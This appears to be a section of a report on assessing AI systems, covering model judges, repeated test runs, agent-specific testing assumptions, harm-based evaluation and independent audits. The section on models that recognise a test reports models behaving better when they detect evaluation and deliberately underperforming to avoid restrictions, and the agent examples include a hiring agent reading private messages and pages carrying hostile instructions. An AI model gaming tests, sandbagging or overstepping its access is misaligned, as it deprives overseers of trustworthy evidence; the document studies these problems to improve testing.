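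The correction also holds only for emails like those the experts rated. A judge that works well in English may miss a promise in Malay, and updating the judge model requires a new comparison. Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a judge may be biased if it belongs to the same model family as the system under test, although PwC has not observed this in its own assessments. Using a judge from another developer is an easy precaution, but both models could still have the same weakness.

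### What changes for agents

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one run per test case is often too few. In another pilot project, Fairly AI tested a tool that scores interview answers. The testers kept the answers fixed while varying the candidates' sex and race, and required a ratio of at least 80% between groups. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) explains that they ran the scoring several times and used statistics to determine the minimum number of runs. If a candidate's score typically varies by four points between runs, the average of 16 independent runs typically varies by only one point.

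With agents, the variation can build up because each step affects the next. If a task has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time. But agents can detect and correct their own mistakes, so the true rate may be higher. An assessor has to run whole tasks repeatedly to measure it.

The assessor also has to judge how the system reached its result, as well as the result itself. A hiring agent may arrange the right interview but read a recruiter's private messages to find a free hour. The assessor needs rules about which actions are acceptable and a log of what the agent did, and should test what happens when a tool fails or a web page contains hostile instructions. If several agents work together, the assessor also has to test them as a group, since one agent may misread another's summary even if each performs well alone.

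Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August, examined how far existing test practice can cope with this. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and worked out what the practices assume about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and compared them with seven properties of agents, including persistent memory, a growing set of tools and the ability to delegate. In their view, these properties weaken all eight. The examples below apply the assumptions to hiring:

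| What testers assume | How a hiring agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| People can describe the range of behaviour in advance | The agent decides to telephone a former employer |
| People can specify the inputs | It searches the web for more about an applicant |
| The system's connections stay the same | The employer links it to the payroll system after the test |
| Behaviour is repeatable | A different first search leads to a different shortlist |
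| Evidence stays current | Notes in its memory change how it ranks people |
| The objective stays the same | Under pressure to fill posts, it begins to favour whoever replies fastest |
| Results for the parts hold for the whole | One agent omits a licence from a summary, and another rejects the applicant |
| A person can supervise the system | A recruiter approves 300 actions a day without reading them |

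Richard and colleagues mostly inferred these weaknesses from the properties and the methods, and ran no experiments. They also relied on public documents, so armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret. The study therefore gives assessors a good list of questions, but it doesn't show how often each assumption fails.

Evidence can go out of date as an agent's memory changes. Suppose that in March an assessor gives the hiring agent, with its memory empty, 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break. The scores differ by more than the permitted amount in 12 pairs, or 1.2%, which is under the 2% limit, so the agent passes. Over the summer, a recruiter happens to reject several applicants with career breaks, and the agent records in its memory that this employer prefers continuous employment. In September, the same test would find excessive differences in 90 pairs, or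 9%, and the agent would fail. Nobody has changed the model, the software or the instructions, and the version number is the same.

The March result and the requirement behind it are both still correct. Richard and colleagues locate the problem in the argument that connects them. Here, the problem is the unstated premise that the agent in September is the same agent that passed in March.

If the memory is left on during the test, the agent could learn from the first pairs and treat the last ones differently, so the 1,000 results would not be independent. A better method is to save copies of the memory after one, three and six months of real use, and to restore the same copy before each CV. The assessor can then report results for each copy and set a date or event after which the results expire. The provider could also prevent the agent from storing notes about applicants' backgrounds, and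 the assessor can check this with ordinary software tests.

Richard and colleagues likewise recommend narrower claims. An assessor may be unable to show that a hiring agent always acts appropriately, but can show that the software blocks any rejection letter a recruiter has not approved. The recruiter could still approve a letter without reading it.

### Choosing tests by possible harm

An assessor of a general model, which has no single application, can start from a possible harm, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital's computer network. The assessor works out what the criminals would have to do, such as find a weakness, write code to exploit it and avoid detection, and then tests whether the model can do these things on a practice network. Another test compares how far novices get with and without the model. Separate tests examine whether the safeguards stop someone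 from using the abilities the model has.

This reverses the order of a protection requirements analysis, which starts from the application. It also concentrates effort on severe harms that someone has already thought of, so it might miss slightly biased career advice given to 100 million people. This is one reason good results for a general model can't replace tests of the applications.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, takes this approach for models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to run state-of-the-art evaluations with suitable methods, which may include benchmarks,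 red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. They also have to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

Under the Code, evaluators should also try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a capable misuser would. They should have enough time, computing power and access to the model, including to versions with few safeguards where appropriate. Signatories should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds no qualified evaluators. These exceptions leave companies considerable discretion, although the AI Office can evaluate models itself under Article 92 of the AI Act.

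### Models that recognise a test

Testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but several developers and outside evaluators have published evidence that this is not always true. Some models have written in their reasoning that a situation looked artificial and was probably a test. In experiments, models have distinguished test conversations from real ones more accurately than chance. Some behaved better when they appeared to recognise a test, and some deliberately scored badly when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers created many of these situations, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

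If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a pass can be much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a model is safe. A safe model passes a test 98% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time, so a pass raises the assessor's confidence to 98%. But if an unsafe model recognises the test 60% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 62% of the time overall, and a pass raises the assessor's confidence only to 79%.

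Repeating the test may not help. If the same clue, such as an implausibly convenient password file, shows the system that every case is a test, 299 passes provide little more evidence than one.

Bad results lose less of their value as evidence, but they also need careful interpretation. A model that treats a scenario as a game may do something it would not do to real people. In tests of ability, a high score shows that the model can do the task, but a low score may mean either that it can't or that it held back.

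Assessors can make tests more realistic by basing them on records of actual use, where privacy allows. They can compare runs where the model's output mentions being tested with runs where it does not, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. With white-box access, they can look for internal signals of recognition, suppress them and see whether the behaviour changes. Monitoring after release can also help, but it detects dangerous behaviour only once the model is in use. A clean test result should therefore carry less weight for claims about how a model tends to behave than it would for a weld camera.

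### The dispute over independent tests

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to investigate such questions. Because developers of foundation models have market power, Mock and colleagues expected them to accept assessment only under pressure from regulators or customers. In November 2026, Germany's TÜV association and TÜV AI.Lab called for independent tests. Their paper *Frontier-KI* proposes evaluations during development, before release and in operation. They also want Germany and Europe to be able to judge the risks of models built elsewhere. Testing organisations with experience in energy, transport or industry would examine how the models work in those settings. The proposal is a political demand and does not create a duty to test.

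Developers have reasons to limit access besides the risk of leaking parameters and trade secrets. Versions without safety filters are dangerous if handled carelessly, and records of use contain customers' private data. Outside tests also take up engineers' time and can delay a release, and few testers have the expertise to examine the most dangerous abilities. Similar concerns arise with ordinary products. In Singapore's pilot, confidentiality, privacy and security constraints caused difficulties for five of the 17 applications, and some testers were reluctant to reveal much about their methods.

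The safeguards that Casper and colleagues describe, such as tests on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, address much of the concern about leaks. The agreement should still allow the tester to publish the verdict and the limits on access. Delay is a real drawback, but developers can reduce it by admitting testers before the model is finished. The shortage of qualified testers is harder to solve. If a legal duty took effect before there were enough of them, it could lead to superficial tests with official approval.

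Part of the TÜV proposal can be carried out without resolving these objections. With the operator's permission, a testing organisation can examine a pumping-station agent in a simulated plant to find out which valves it can open and whether a conventional safety system overrides it. This does not require the model's parameters. Tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed do need the developer's help, and these are the tests for which Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels require more than the company's own statements.
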